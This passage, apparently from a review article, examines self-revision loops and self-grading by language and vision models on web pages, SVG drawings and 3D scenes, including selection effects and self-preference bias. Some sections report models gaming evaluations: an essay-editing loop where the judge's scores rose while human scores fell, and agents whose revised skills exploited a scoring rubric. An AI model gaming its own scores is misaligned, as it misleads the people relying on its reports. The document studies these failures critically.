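Luck also explains much of Sansford and colleagues' finding that Sonnet 4.5's best version came after the first draft for 86 percent of tasks. Three of the four versions come after the first draft, so if all four were equally good, this would happen 75 percent of the time by chance. Ties raise that rate because they go to the later version. With noise of 0.49 points and scores in steps of a quarter point, the rate expected by chance is about 81 percent. The averages for each round are better evidence of improvement because they include every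 page regardless of its score.

ReLook's rule that a revision must beat the best score so far is open to the same problem. Under this rule, accepted scores always rise, whether or not the pages improve. Li and colleagues adopted the rule because a revision could score lower than the page it replaced, even when the critic's suggestions were good. They make up to ten attempts to get a revision that passes, and don't score the accepted revision again. Suppose all ten attempts are as good as the first draft and their scores differ only by chance. The first draft is kept only if it has the highest of the 11 scores, so the loop will accept a revision 10 times out of 11.

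*VisRefiner* (2026) reports a case in which the best scores rose while the pages got slightly worse on average. The task is to recreate a web page from a screenshot, so a program can compute how closely the result matches the target. When the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B revised its pages five times, the average match fell from 87.5 to 86.6, but the average for the best version so far rose from 87.5 to 87.9. Someone who saw only the best-version scores would wrongly conclude that the model's revisions were typically improving its pages.

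### Revision helps bad drafts most

*VisRefiner* also tests the effect of a single revision on two sets of web pages, Design2Code and a harder version with denser layouts. The score averages five measures: how many blocks match the target, the text, block position, colour, and overall visual similarity. GPT-4o's pages improved from 78.8 to 84.0 on the harder set but fell from 90.2 to 89.9 on Design2Code. Claude 3 Opus gained 4.7 points on the harder set and lost 0.2 on Design2Code.

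Most of the improvement on the hard pages came from restoring missing content. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised its pages, the block-match score rose from 61.7 to 71.9 and the text score from 91.1 to 96.5. Position, colour and overall similarity all got slightly worse, with colour falling from 84.4 to 83.0. A missing section is probably easier to notice and repair than a slightly wrong colour. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may handle detail better.

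*VisRefiner* includes the human test that the Amazon study lacks. Annotators compared each revised page with the same model's first draft. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they saw no difference in nearly half of the pairs. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B visibly improved more pages, but annotators still saw no difference in many pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to revise its pages made visible changes more often, but it also made pages worse slightly more often.

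A more recent test with browser games shows the same levelling off. In *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a critic based on GPT-5.6 Terra plays each game for up to eight turns and describes what is wrong, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B revises the code. A separate benchmark scores the result, so the critic doesn't judge whether its own advice worked. The total score rose from 68.8 to 71.5 in the first round and 75.2 in the second, then fell to 74.2 in the third.

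The paper also tested a trained version of the Qwen model in the loop. Its first drafts already scored 75.3, and three rounds of revision raised this to only 76.9. Scores for appearance rose from 87.5 to 91.1, while scores for how well the games worked went from 63.2 to 62.7. Judging this loop by screenshots would therefore have overestimated how much the games improved.

A visitor's ability to complete a task is a more objective measure than appearance or similarity. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, had two models build copies of real websites. Gemini 3.8 Flash then revised the sites using critiques from four sources. A Codex agent attempted 100 tasks on the original sites and on each revised version.

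| Source of the critique | Sites by Inkling Small | Sites by Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original site) | 81% | 94% |
| Gemini reading the code | 86% | 97% |
| Gemini operating the site | 86% | 95% |
| Gemini watching recordings of people using the site | 85% | 94% |
| Comments written by people | 83% | 93% |

Every kind of critique helped the weaker sites, while the stronger ones changed little. One percentage point is a single task, so the differences between kinds of critique could easily be chance. In this test, critiques based on reading the code led to as many completed tasks as critiques based on operating the site. The reviser was a different model from the one that built the sites, so the results aren't evidence about self-revision.

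All of this suggests stopping early. *GVR-Coder* (2026), which repairs SVG diagrams with Gemini 3 Pro as the verifier, allows at most three rounds because further rounds brought almost no gain. That fits the Anthropic engineer's preference for middle versions.

### One model trained to draw and to criticise

Most of these systems use a general-purpose model as the critic. *IntroSVG* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both to draw icons and simple pictures in SVG from a written description and to critique the results. After each attempt, the model receives the description and the rendered picture, and returns a score out of 10, a critique and suggestions. It stops when the score reaches 9.5 or after three rounds of revision.

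The Qwen model grades its own drawings by a standard it learned from GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues collected about 50,000 flawed drafts and showed GPT-4o each one beside a high-quality reference drawing. GPT-4o scored the draft and explained what was wrong with it. The Qwen model then learned to produce the same assessment without seeing the reference, and to produce the reference drawing from the flawed draft and its critique. In a second stage, GPT-4o scored five drawings for each of 10,000 descriptions, and the model learned to draw more like the higher-scoring ones.

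Wang and colleagues measured the results with automatic metrics outside the loop. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the visual features of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower number means a closer match. FID fell from 29.76 for the first drafts to 28.69, 27.65 and finally 26.18. Scores also rose from 4.8372 to 4.8894 on a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture. The loop returns the drawing it has when it stops, rather than the one with the highest score, so the selection effect doesn't inflate these gains.

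Revising improves these metrics, but the gains are small compared with those from training, which had already lowered the FID from 71.10 to 29.76. They also don't show whether people would prefer the revised drawings. The FID measures how closely a whole set of pictures resembles a reference collection. The model had learned to revise drafts into drawings from that same kind of collection, so some improvement in FID was to be expected.

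Wang and colleagues also ran the loop on general-purpose models without extra training. Grok-4 appeared to improve the most, with its FID falling from 41.39 to 32.85. But in the paper's main comparison, Grok-4 scored 33.07 without any revision, only 0.22 worse than its score after the loop. GPT-5's FID fell from 35.87 to 32.68 in the loop, but its single drafts scored 34.07 in the main comparison, and measured from there the gain is less than half as large. The two experiments may have used different prompts or samples, but until that is clear, the results for these models are weak evidence that self-revision works.

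### When the score rises and the quality falls

A loop's gains may be smaller than they look, and its score can even rise while the work gets worse. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed the second problem in an experiment with text. The same model edited college application essays and graded them after each edit. It started from 23 essays written by people and revised each one five times.

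Three human annotators with humanities backgrounds graded every version using the judge's rubric. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last rounds. This is reward hacking without any training, driven only by the judge's comments and scores in the conversation.

The judge's scores and the human scores rose together on one part of the rubric, grammar and punctuation. On parts that require more taste, such as depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one edit or later declined. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge were susceptible to the same shortcuts. In a sample run printed in the paper, the first edit mostly rephrased the essay's sentences, and the judge raised its mark for detail from 5 to 8. Later in the same run, the author returned the essay with no apparent changes, but the judge lowered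 its mark for detail from 9 to 7.

A shared model was not enough to produce the effect. Pan and colleagues varied whether the author and judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge and the people appeared when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger when both saw three. When one role saw more than the other, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though it may still have existed, since each condition had only 23 essays. All four conditions used the same model in both roles, so what each role had seen must have made a difference.

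Pan and colleagues also had the same model grade each essay without the conversation history, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore seem to have come from grading inside the editing conversation rather than from a general inability to grade essays.

GPT-4 did better. It still gave higher scores than humans did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. The GPT-3.5 result shows that a rising score in a revision loop isn't sufficient evidence of improvement, but it doesn't predict what today's models will do, because they are far more capable than either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

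None of the studies above repeats the whole experiment for visual work, with people scoring each round of a loop in which one model both produces and grades the output. In *Rubrics as Visual-Repair Context for Self-Evolving UI-to-Code Generation* (2026), GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 recreated 60 web pages over ten rounds, once with plain self-revision and once with rubrics to guide the repairs. Two of the paper's authors compared the results and clearly preferred the pages made with rubrics. This result supports telling a model what to check, but it doesn't show whether ten rounds of plain self-revision made the first draft better or worse.

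Visual revision loops may be harder to get right than text ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of self-improving systems, finds that the signal for whether a revision worked is weaker for images than for text. It also reports that the strongest multimodal systems increasingly rely on outside sources, such as object detectors or retrieved material, instead of the model's own judgement.

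The Amazon loop avoids the condition that was most harmful in the essay experiment. Its visual critic receives only the request and the current screenshot, with no record of its earlier criticisms or the improver's attempts to address them. A coding agent that does everything in a single conversation lacks this protection. Giving the final screenshot and the original request to the same model in a new conversation takes very little extra work, and in the essay experiment this kind of separation brought the scores back close to those of human readers.

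## Do models favour their own work, and does a separate grader help?

Grading in a new conversation removes one source of inflated marks, but the grader is still the same model and may give a page a higher score because it resembles what the model would have made. This bias is called self-preference, and it means that a grader scores its own output higher than equally good output from others.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for graders that take images and text, compares the average marks that graders gave to responses from three models, and reports that graders tended to favour their own. Higher marks alone don't prove self-preference, because an unbiased grader would also mark its own responses highest if they were the best.

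### Subtracting what the work deserves

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, deal with this by comparing the grader with a reference judgement. Their DBG score (for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge) is

DBG = w − w*

Here w is the share of comparisons in which a grader picks its own work over a rival's, and w* is the share in which the reference picks the grader's work.

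Suppose models A and B each build a pricing page for 100 clients, and A grades each pair, preferring its own page 60 times. If a panel of designers also prefers A's page 60 times, the DBG score is 0, and A's preference for its own pages is justified. If the designers prefer A's page only 50 times, the score is 10 percentage points, and A favours its own work. If they prefer it 65 times, the score is −5 percentage points, and A undervalues its own work even though it usually picks its own page.

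The experiments produced a case similar to the last one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0 percent of the time. The reference picked Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although it seemed to favour them slightly when compared only with Llama.

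A DBG score also depends on how evenly matched the two models are. Chen and colleagues assume that a grader picks its own work with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the gap in quality, b is the grader's bias towards itself, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With b at 0.5 and two equally good answers, the grader picks its own 62 percent of the time instead of 50, a DBG score of 12 points. If its answers are far better, with δ at 3, the same bias raises the share only from 95 to 97 percent. A score near zero may therefore reflect a large gap in quality between the models rather than a lack of bias.

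Because human judgements are expensive, these experiments used the combined vote of three other models as the reference. The vote matched human annotators' judgements on 74 of 100 pairs of answers. The stronger model received 66 percent of the wins under the vote and 63 percent under the annotators' judgements. Those totals are close because many of the disagreements cancel out, but the three-point gap is as large as several of the DBG scores reported for big models.

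### Self-preference in text

The clearest pattern in Chen and colleagues' results is that small models have much higher DBG scores than large ones. Against the same rival, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters had a score of 41.7 points, and one with 14 billion had a score of 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models are fairer because they are better at judging.

Much of the small models' score could come from guessing rather than favouritism. A grader that guesses at random gives each side about half the wins. If a very weak model should win only 8 percent of comparisons, random guessing would give it a DBG score of about 42 points, even with no preference for its own work. The measure works best when the grader is competent and the two models are about equally good.

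In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and every model favoured itself. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Guessing is an unlikely explanation for this bias in the strong models, because a strong model that guessed would give its own work fewer wins than it deserves. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, uses human labels to measure how much more a judge favours a related model's answers than people do. It then subtracts the same excess for six control judges, which removes preferences that models share and people don't, such as for longer answers. Some self-preference remained for most pairs and criteria.

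Other tests find no self-preference, or find the reverse. When Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its own translations in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), its marks were not significantly different from Grok 4.3's (0.3 points higher) and were 2.4 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro's. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 judges pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answer, according to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). *A Shared Taste* also looked for self-preference in earlier data and detected none. It cites a finding that strong judges' preference for their own answers to checkable questions is mostly justified, because those answers are correct.

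Self-preference in text is therefore common but uneven, and its size in one model says little about its size in another.

### Twelve models grade one another's captions

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) extended the test to VLMs in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without, which produced about 1.3 million scores.

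To separate preference from quality, Koyama and colleagues put the average scores in a grid, with a row for each caption writer and a column for each grader. They first rescaled the columns so that all graders had the same average and spread, which removes differences in strictness. Then they rescaled each row, which removes differences in quality, because good captions get high marks from everyone. Each resulting score shows how many standard deviations a grader is above or below the group's average for that writer. They call a model's score for its own captions its philautia score, after the Greek word for self-love.

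All twelve philautia scores were above zero, with and without the human captions. With the human captions, GPT-4o scored 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.64 and InternVL2.5-8B 3.02. These scores show the direction of the bias but not its size in marks. With twelve graders, the score can't go much above 3.3, and a tiny difference in marks can produce a score near that limit if the graders nearly agree about a writer. The baseline also comes from other models' marks, so the scores would not reveal a preference that all twelve share.

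Related models also favoured each other. When four models built on Qwen graded one another, nine of the twelve grader-writer pairings had positive scores. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that inherited parts of its training pipeline.

Averaging several graders reduced this bias. A weighted panel of five models had a philautia (self-preference) score of 0.15, making it more neutral than GPT-4o. But it was no better at predicting human ratings. Its Kendall correlation with them was almost the same as GPT-4o's on one set of captions (0.564 against 0.561) and slightly lower on another (0.590 against 0.615).

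The DBG study and the caption study both measure models' preference for their own text. Koyama and colleagues' graders looked at images, but they graded sentences. Neither study shows whether a model overrates a web page or picture that it made.

### Pages and pictures from the grader's own family

A few studies test graders on visual work from their own model family, though none combines a large sample with several human judges. *The Single-File Test* (2026) is the closest to the pricing page. In it, Gemini and one human evaluator scored videos of web pages made by various models, and Gemini didn't know which model had made each page. Gemini was generally more lenient than the human, especially about whether pages worked. In 11 experiments it rated Gemini's page higher on overall performance, and the human agreed every time. On interface design, the human disagreed in about a quarter of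 the cases where Gemini favoured its own page. The author concludes that Gemini was a lenient grader, but that the results neither prove nor rule out self-preference.

*EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for self-preference in partly visual work. Models wrote illustrated explanations of school problems and drew the diagrams in code. Four of the eight grading criteria concern the rendered diagrams. Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 both graded explanations of the same 20 problems.

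| Explanations by | GPT-5's grade | Gemini's grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 79.6 | 88.8 | −9.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.8 | 81.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 74.6 | 67.8 | +6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 63.4 | +9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 61.2 | +20.6 |

GPT-5 ranked its own output first, while Gemini ranked GPT-5's output last. Bi and colleagues conclude that both graders favour their own work, and that GPT-5's bias is more than twice as large as Gemini's.

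The middle rows suggest that the graders favour their own work less than the raw differences imply. GPT-5's marks are closer together than Gemini's, so it scores weak work higher than Gemini does, whoever made it. A straight line fitted to the other three models predicts that GPT-5 would score its own explanations about 11 points higher than Gemini does, and Gemini's explanations about 7 points lower. After this rough correction, about 10 points of possible favouritism remain for GPT-5 and only 2 for Gemini. Some of the 10 points could come from Gemini marking GPT-5 too harshly, because the test had no human scores to show which grader was right.

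Graders seem to show little favouritism towards images from their own company's models. *VIF-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score pictures by two OpenAI GPT-Image models and two Google Nano Banana models. On average, GPT-5 scored the OpenAI models 0.35 points higher than the Google ones, and Gemini scored them about 0.7 points higher. If each grader favoured its own company, Gemini's gap would be smaller than GPT-5's or reversed. Because both graders scored the same pictures, this comparison doesn't need human scores as a reference.

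*MDMR-Bench* (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as grader and found that the same three image models ranked highest, one from OpenAI and two from Google. But Gemini had written the checklists that both graders used, so any preference built into them would have affected both sets of scores.

Graders can also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with authorship. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a system that draws scientific diagrams with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first with a score of 56.5 when Gemini 3.1 Pro graded it, but last with 18.3 when OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra did. The pictures often had dangling or disconnected arrows, which Astra treated as disqualifying and Gemini overlooked. Someone who saw only the scores could mistake this difference for bias.

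### Familiar style, shared blind spots and shared conversation

Three explanations of self-preference recur in this research, and they call for different remedies.

A grader may reward a familiar style. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites evidence that judges give higher scores to text whose wording they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model usually finds its own sentences predictable, so it favours them even if it doesn't recognise them as its own. To test the effect of style, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style while keeping their content. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

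Style is a plausible reason for the drop, but the strong model that did the rewriting may also have brought the weaker answers closer in quality to the stronger ones. A grader that guesses a lot would then have a lower DBG score even if its preferences hadn't changed. Scores were also lower when models shared training data. Two models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the same conversations scored 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that their developers had tuned separately.

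A model can also overrate its own work without favouring it, because as grader it misses the same fault it missed when producing the work. In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a picture of some wood as beehives with a beekeeper. It then gave its own caption the maximum score, while most of the other models gave the caption a lower score than they usually gave. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale in their medical-image experiment, where models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own.

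A test with planted faults could distinguish these two causes. A preference for familiar style should raise the scores of both sound and faulty work, while a blind spot should raise only the scores of work with faults the grader can't detect. For web pages, an experimenter could give two pages the same colours and typefaces, add a known fault to one, and compare the scores. None of the visual studies above does this.

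Shared conversation is the easiest cause to isolate, since the experimenter can keep the model and the work the same and change only what the grader has seen. Khullar and colleagues did this with code patches, and Pan and colleagues with essays. Jin and colleagues' models had no shared conversation and saw no author's name, so neither can explain their result. However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites work in which the label "self" shifted scores by itself, although most of the apparent self-preference in that work disappeared after controls for quality and strictness.

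Grading in a fresh conversation with names removed keeps the history and the label from influencing the model. Only a different model can address a preference for familiar style or the first model's blind spots, and it may share those blind spots. *FullFront* (2025), a benchmark for web development, includes a question about two buttons on a course page. Every model tested said one button sat higher than the other and missed that both had the same font weight. On a question about several screenshots, they all said a "Bestseller" tag was above the title when it was at the bottom of the card. These examples were chosen to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often models from different developers share an error.

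### Can a VLM pick out its own best answer?

A model's blind spots limit its ability to choose between its own drafts. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aha Moment Revisited*, tested this with five VLMs of 2 to 7 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each model answered each maths question about an image four or eight times. In one condition, the model read its answers and chose the best. In the other, a program took the most common answer.

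The most common answer was right more often than the model's own choice in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, test set and number of answers. Choosing sometimes made results worse than giving a single answer. VLAA-Thinker-3B got 44.2 percent of the geometry questions right with a single answer, 27.5 percent when it chose among four, and 46.4 percent with the most common answer. Wu and colleagues noticed that such models tended to solve the question again instead of judging the answers they were given. Choosing did help R1-VL-7B, which rose from 39.7 to 44.6 percent.

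Wu and colleagues also hid the image during the choosing step and report that the models did better without it. Their figures support only the weaker claim that the image did not reliably help, since seeing it raised accuracy in nine of the combinations, lowered it in ten and made no difference in one. This is still a poor result, because seeing a diagram should help a model check an answer about it.

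These are small models from 2025, and a geometry answer is right or wrong in a way that a page layout isn't. Majority voting did best in this comparison, but it can't be used for web pages, because no two drafts are the same and a program can't count which one occurs most often. A visual loop that picks the best of several drafts has to rely on the kind of judgement that these models were bad at.

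### Anthropic's separate design grader

The most detailed account of a separate visual grader is a March 2026 post by Rajasekaran, the Anthropic engineer whose page-building loop was discussed earlier. When Rajasekaran asked agents to evaluate their own work, they praised it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no software test can determine whether a layout looks polished or generic.

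Rajasekaran's answer was to have one Claude agent build the page and another grade it. Both received the same four criteria:

- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with an identity of its own.
- Originality: whether a human designer would recognise deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, and so do telltale signs of AI generation such as purple gradients over white cards.
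- Craft: the hierarchy of type, consistent spacing, harmonious colours and sufficient contrast.
- Functionality: whether visitors can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing.

Claude already did well on craft and functionality, so Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality. To calibrate the grader, Rajasekaran showed it examples with detailed score breakdowns. This brought its marks closer to Rajasekaran's taste and reduced score drift from round to round.

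The grader explored each live page in a browser before scoring it. After each of the 5 to 15 rounds, the generator decided whether to refine the current design or start again with a different look. The ninth version of a site for a Dutch art museum was a tidy, dark landing page. In the tenth, the generator replaced it with a room in 3D perspective that had a checkered floor, pictures on the walls and doorways to other galleries.

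A separate grader was still lenient towards work by language models until Rajasekaran tuned it, but making it sceptical proved far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. In a later version of the system that built whole applications, tuning meant repeatedly reading the grader's logs, finding verdicts that Rajasekaran disagreed with, and rewriting its instructions. Even then, the grader missed small layout problems, as well as bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly.

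The scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last. The wording of the criteria also shaped the pages; a phrase saying that the best designs are "museum quality" pushed them towards one particular look. The first version of a page, made before any feedback from the grader, was better than a page made without the criteria, so some of the improvement came from giving the generator the criteria, which doesn't require a grader.

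This is the account of one engineer, who wrote the criteria, chose the examples, tuned the grader and judged the results, without a blind comparison by other people. The comparison between a single agent and the full system on the video game maker doesn't show how much the grader contributed, because the full system also had a planner and cost more than 20 times as much. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran found that the grader was unnecessary overhead for tasks the generator could already do reliably.

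Both agents were Claude. The experience therefore supports giving the grader its own conversation, instructions and examples, but it doesn't show whether using a different model would help, and a different model is what would be needed to address shared blind spots.

An outside judge can catch problems that a loop's own scoring misses. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that wrote reports and gradually revised their own skills. The skills came to exploit the scoring rubric, which an independent judge detected. After the rubric was fixed, a judge preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 percent of the pairs where it picked a winner. The reports were text, and the judge in this final comparison was again a model.

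### When another model distorts the work more

Liu (2026) reports in *Multimodal Evaluator Preference Collapse* that grading by another model can cause more distortion than self-grading. The experiments tested how an agent learns which strategy to use. For each task, DeepSeek-chat wrote an answer using one of 11 strategies, such as "synthesis" or "step by step", and a grader compared it with an answer written step by step. A win raised the strategy's weight by 8 percent and a loss lowered it by 4 percent. Strategies with more weight were used more often in later rounds.

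Liu measured how uneven the final weights were by dividing their standard deviation by their mean, which gives 0 when all weights are equal. With GPT-4o as grader, the result was 1.46, and "step by step" had 48 percent of the weight. The result was 0.46 when DeepSeek graded itself and 0.72 when coin flips replaced the grader.

A second experiment trained the weights on text tasks and then on visual ones, and checked whether preferences from the text tasks carried over to the visual ones. When a different model was the grader, they carried over in every 30-round run except two of the seven graded by Qwen-plus, which Liu left out of the statistics. Liu found no carry-over in 29 of the 30 runs where DeepSeek graded itself, and therefore recommends self-grading or a panel of graders.

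However, the measure tracks how evenly the weights are spread over strategies, which is not the same as the quality of the work. A grader that cannot tell which answers are better could also leave the weights fairly even. Zero carry-over is not necessarily a good sign either, since in runs with another grader, Liu interprets it as a sign that one strategy had taken over completely. Liu also warns that the stability of self-grading may come at the expense of genuine quality assessment.

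The study is also small, and its first comparison rests on 16 rounds with GPT-4o. Most of the "visual" tasks were written descriptions without pictures. Ten runs used real images, but GPT-4o-mini graded those, so the study never tests self-grading of anything visual. DeepSeek is the only model that grades itself, so the difference might arise because DeepSeek is an undecided grader no matter who wrote the answers. Having it grade another model's answers would help settle that.

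Liu's results give a reason not to trust a grader just because it comes from another developer. If GPT-4o favours step-by-step answers, an agent that learns from its judgments will produce them even when they don't suit the task. Rajasekaran saw something similar when two words in the criteria changed how the pages looked.

Adding a second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a VLM with 4 billion parameters chose which of several generated images to return. It did barely better than chance and picked the first image in 48.8 percent of cases. Its choices were more reliable when it picked the same image after the order changed. Agreement with a weaker VLM that also favoured the first image did not help identify its good choices. A larger model from the first VLM's family showed almost no such bias, so in this case the improvement came from using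 a more capable grader rather than an unrelated one.

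## Which errors does a render hide from the model that made it?

Even a capable, unbiased grader can judge only what the picture contains. Suppose an agent rebuilds a living room in Blender, then enlarges the whole scene by 25 percent, including the camera's distance from every object. The renders look exactly the same. In *Looking Right Is Not Being Right*, Long, Lin and colleagues (2026) made this change to three scenes derived from laser scans, and the scenes lost 58.5 points on a 100-point scale of geometric accuracy.

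Perspective explains why the pictures stay the same. If a point lies X metres to the side of the camera and Z metres in front of it, its horizontal position in the picture is

x = fX / Z

where f depends on the lens. Enlarging the scene multiplies both X and Z by 1.25, and the two factors cancel. The same holds for vertical positions. Someone who measures the scene to see whether a cabinet fits between the sofa and the wall will get the wrong answer, and neither a person nor a model could discover the error from the renders alone.

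A short query in Blender would reveal the error, because a door that should be 2 metres tall is 2.5 metres tall in the enlarged room. Measuring the door is an external check, meaning a test whose result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Models can run such checks on their own work, but the evidence below suggests they rarely do so unprompted.

### Scoring a room against a laser scan

Long and colleagues gave agents walkthrough videos of 30 real rooms and had them rebuild each room as an editable Blender scene. Laser scans of the same rooms served as the reference. Before scoring a scene, a program turned and shifted it to fit the scan as well as possible, but didn't resize it. The program then measured three things:

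- Surfaces (S): how well the surfaces of the scene and the scan coincide, averaged over tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 centimetres. Missing and surplus surfaces both lower the score.
- Views (V): whether objects are at the right distance from the camera, within 10 centimetres, and whether their edges fall in the right places.
- Layout (L): whether the furniture is where the scan has it, within 10 centimetres. Large walls and floors would otherwise drown out a misplaced chair.

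Each part is divided by the score that a real scan would get, with a maximum of 1. The overall score is

G = 100 × ∛(S × V × L)

Because the score multiplies the parts, one bad part lowers the total sharply. A scene with 0.9 for surfaces, 0.9 for views and 0.1 for layout scores 43, although the plain average of the three would be 63.

Enlargement lowers the score so much because of the tolerances. A room 4 metres wide becomes 5 metres wide, so even when the program centres it on the scan, two opposite walls are each half a metre out of place.

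Long and colleagues also mirrored the test scenes and rotated, shifted or removed furniture. The geometric score fell sharply each time, but render similarity, measured automatically by comparing neural network features of two videos, barely changed. Anyone who looks can see that a chair is missing, so these cases reveal a weakness of the similarity measure rather than a limit of rendering.

They then applied both measures to more than 2,000 published reconstructions by other systems. Across 54 system configurations, average render similarity and average geometric accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.79. Among rooms rebuilt by the same configuration, the median correlation was only 0.10. Render similarity can therefore help a developer choose a system, but it gives an agent revising one room almost no indication of whether that room is accurate.

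### What agents gained from seeing their renders

A VLM may notice more than a similarity measure does, so Long and colleagues also compared agents that could look at their own renders with agents that couldn't. In some runs, the agents also received the camera's position and direction for each frame, as measured by the recording device. In others, they received estimated camera positions and a point cloud, a set of 3D points that another program had computed from the video. The table gives the average geometric score for three OpenAI models.

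| What the agent had | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 41.1 | 46.2 | 51.4 |
| Video and sight of its renders | 43.3 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| Video and measured camera | 60.7 | 63.2 | 75.9 |
| Video, measured camera and sight of its renders | 61.5 | 63.9 | 74.1 |
| Video, estimated camera and point cloud | 64.8 | 69.4 | 73.1 |

For comparison, a surface that a standard program fitted to the same point cloud scored 75.9.

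When the agents had only the video, seeing their renders raised their scores by 1.7 to 4.6 points. Across five models the average gain was 2.6 points, and only Sol's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of that gain depends on how the scoring treats rooms that an agent built as mirror images. With measured camera data, seeing the renders made no detectable difference to geometry for any of the three models. The camera data added 17.0 to 24.5 points.

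The agents acted on what they saw. With a measured camera, all three models' renders moved closer to the video on all five measures of appearance, and 8 of those 15 changes were statistically clear. Astra worked longer when it could see its renders, averaging 112 turns per scene instead of 64. The extra work made its pictures more like the video but did not make the room more accurate.

These results come from one run per room and condition, with models from a single developer, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. But the difference in value between the camera data and the renders is too large for these limitations to explain.

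### Choosing between two renders

A second model looking at the same pictures faces the same problem. In *LEGO-Anything*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had six OpenAI models rebuild simulated scenes in Blender, each from a single image. Because the images came from a simulator, a program could score every result against the exact original geometry. A judge model then picked the better of two renders of the same case, and the researchers checked its choice against those scores.

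Models judging their own scenes agreed with the measured geometry 45.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and with the measured appearance 62.2 percent of the time. Models judging one another's scenes did about the same, at 45.4 and 63.9 percent. A separate grader can help when the first one favours its own style or has blind spots, but it can't recover information missing from the picture.

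Some disagreement about geometry was unavoidable in this test, because the geometry score compares distances from the camera without first resizing the scene, so it includes errors of overall size that no render can show. The appearance score is the share of pixels whose colours nearly match the original, so a slight shift of the camera can lower it even when the scene looks just as good. The judges may therefore have been better at assessing appearance than 62 percent suggests.

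A model that can't tell which of two scenes is better will also fail to notice when an edit makes a scene worse. Li and colleagues scored every intermediate version and found that 29.6 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's edits lowered the score. Its final scenes scored an average of 3.2 points below their best earlier versions, a large loss for a model that averaged about 15 points out of 100.

To limit this damage, Li and colleagues built a plug-in that gives the agent a better starting scene, measures each revision against the reference image, and returns to the last accepted version when a revision makes the scene worse. On 42 office scenes, the plug-in raised the scores of the three GPT-5.6 models by 55 to 63 percent, or about 7 to 8 points. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, gained only 2.1 percent. The comparison used all three parts together, so it doesn't show how much returning to earlier versions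 contributed.

The plug-in's measurements are estimates. One program outlines the objects in the reference image, another estimates which are nearer, and the plug-in compares the scene with both results. Neither comparison would change if the agent enlarged the scene and its camera together, so the plug-in would not detect the error described at the start of this section.

A system can determine a scene's overall size only if it knows the real size of something in it. *MAVE* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses people as the reference when rebuilding film shots as simple 3D scenes. Making an actor taller and moving the actor away from the camera in proportion leaves the picture unchanged. But the actor's feet usually have to rest on something, and if an adult then turns out to be 2.5 metres tall, the scene is wrong. Automatic checks report such conflicts to the agent, which must fix or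 justify them. Overall scores were 27.5 to 41.1 points higher than those of the same agents working alone. The system also supplies the camera path and the actors' poses, so the gain can't be credited specifically to the checks.

### Agents measure the input but not the result

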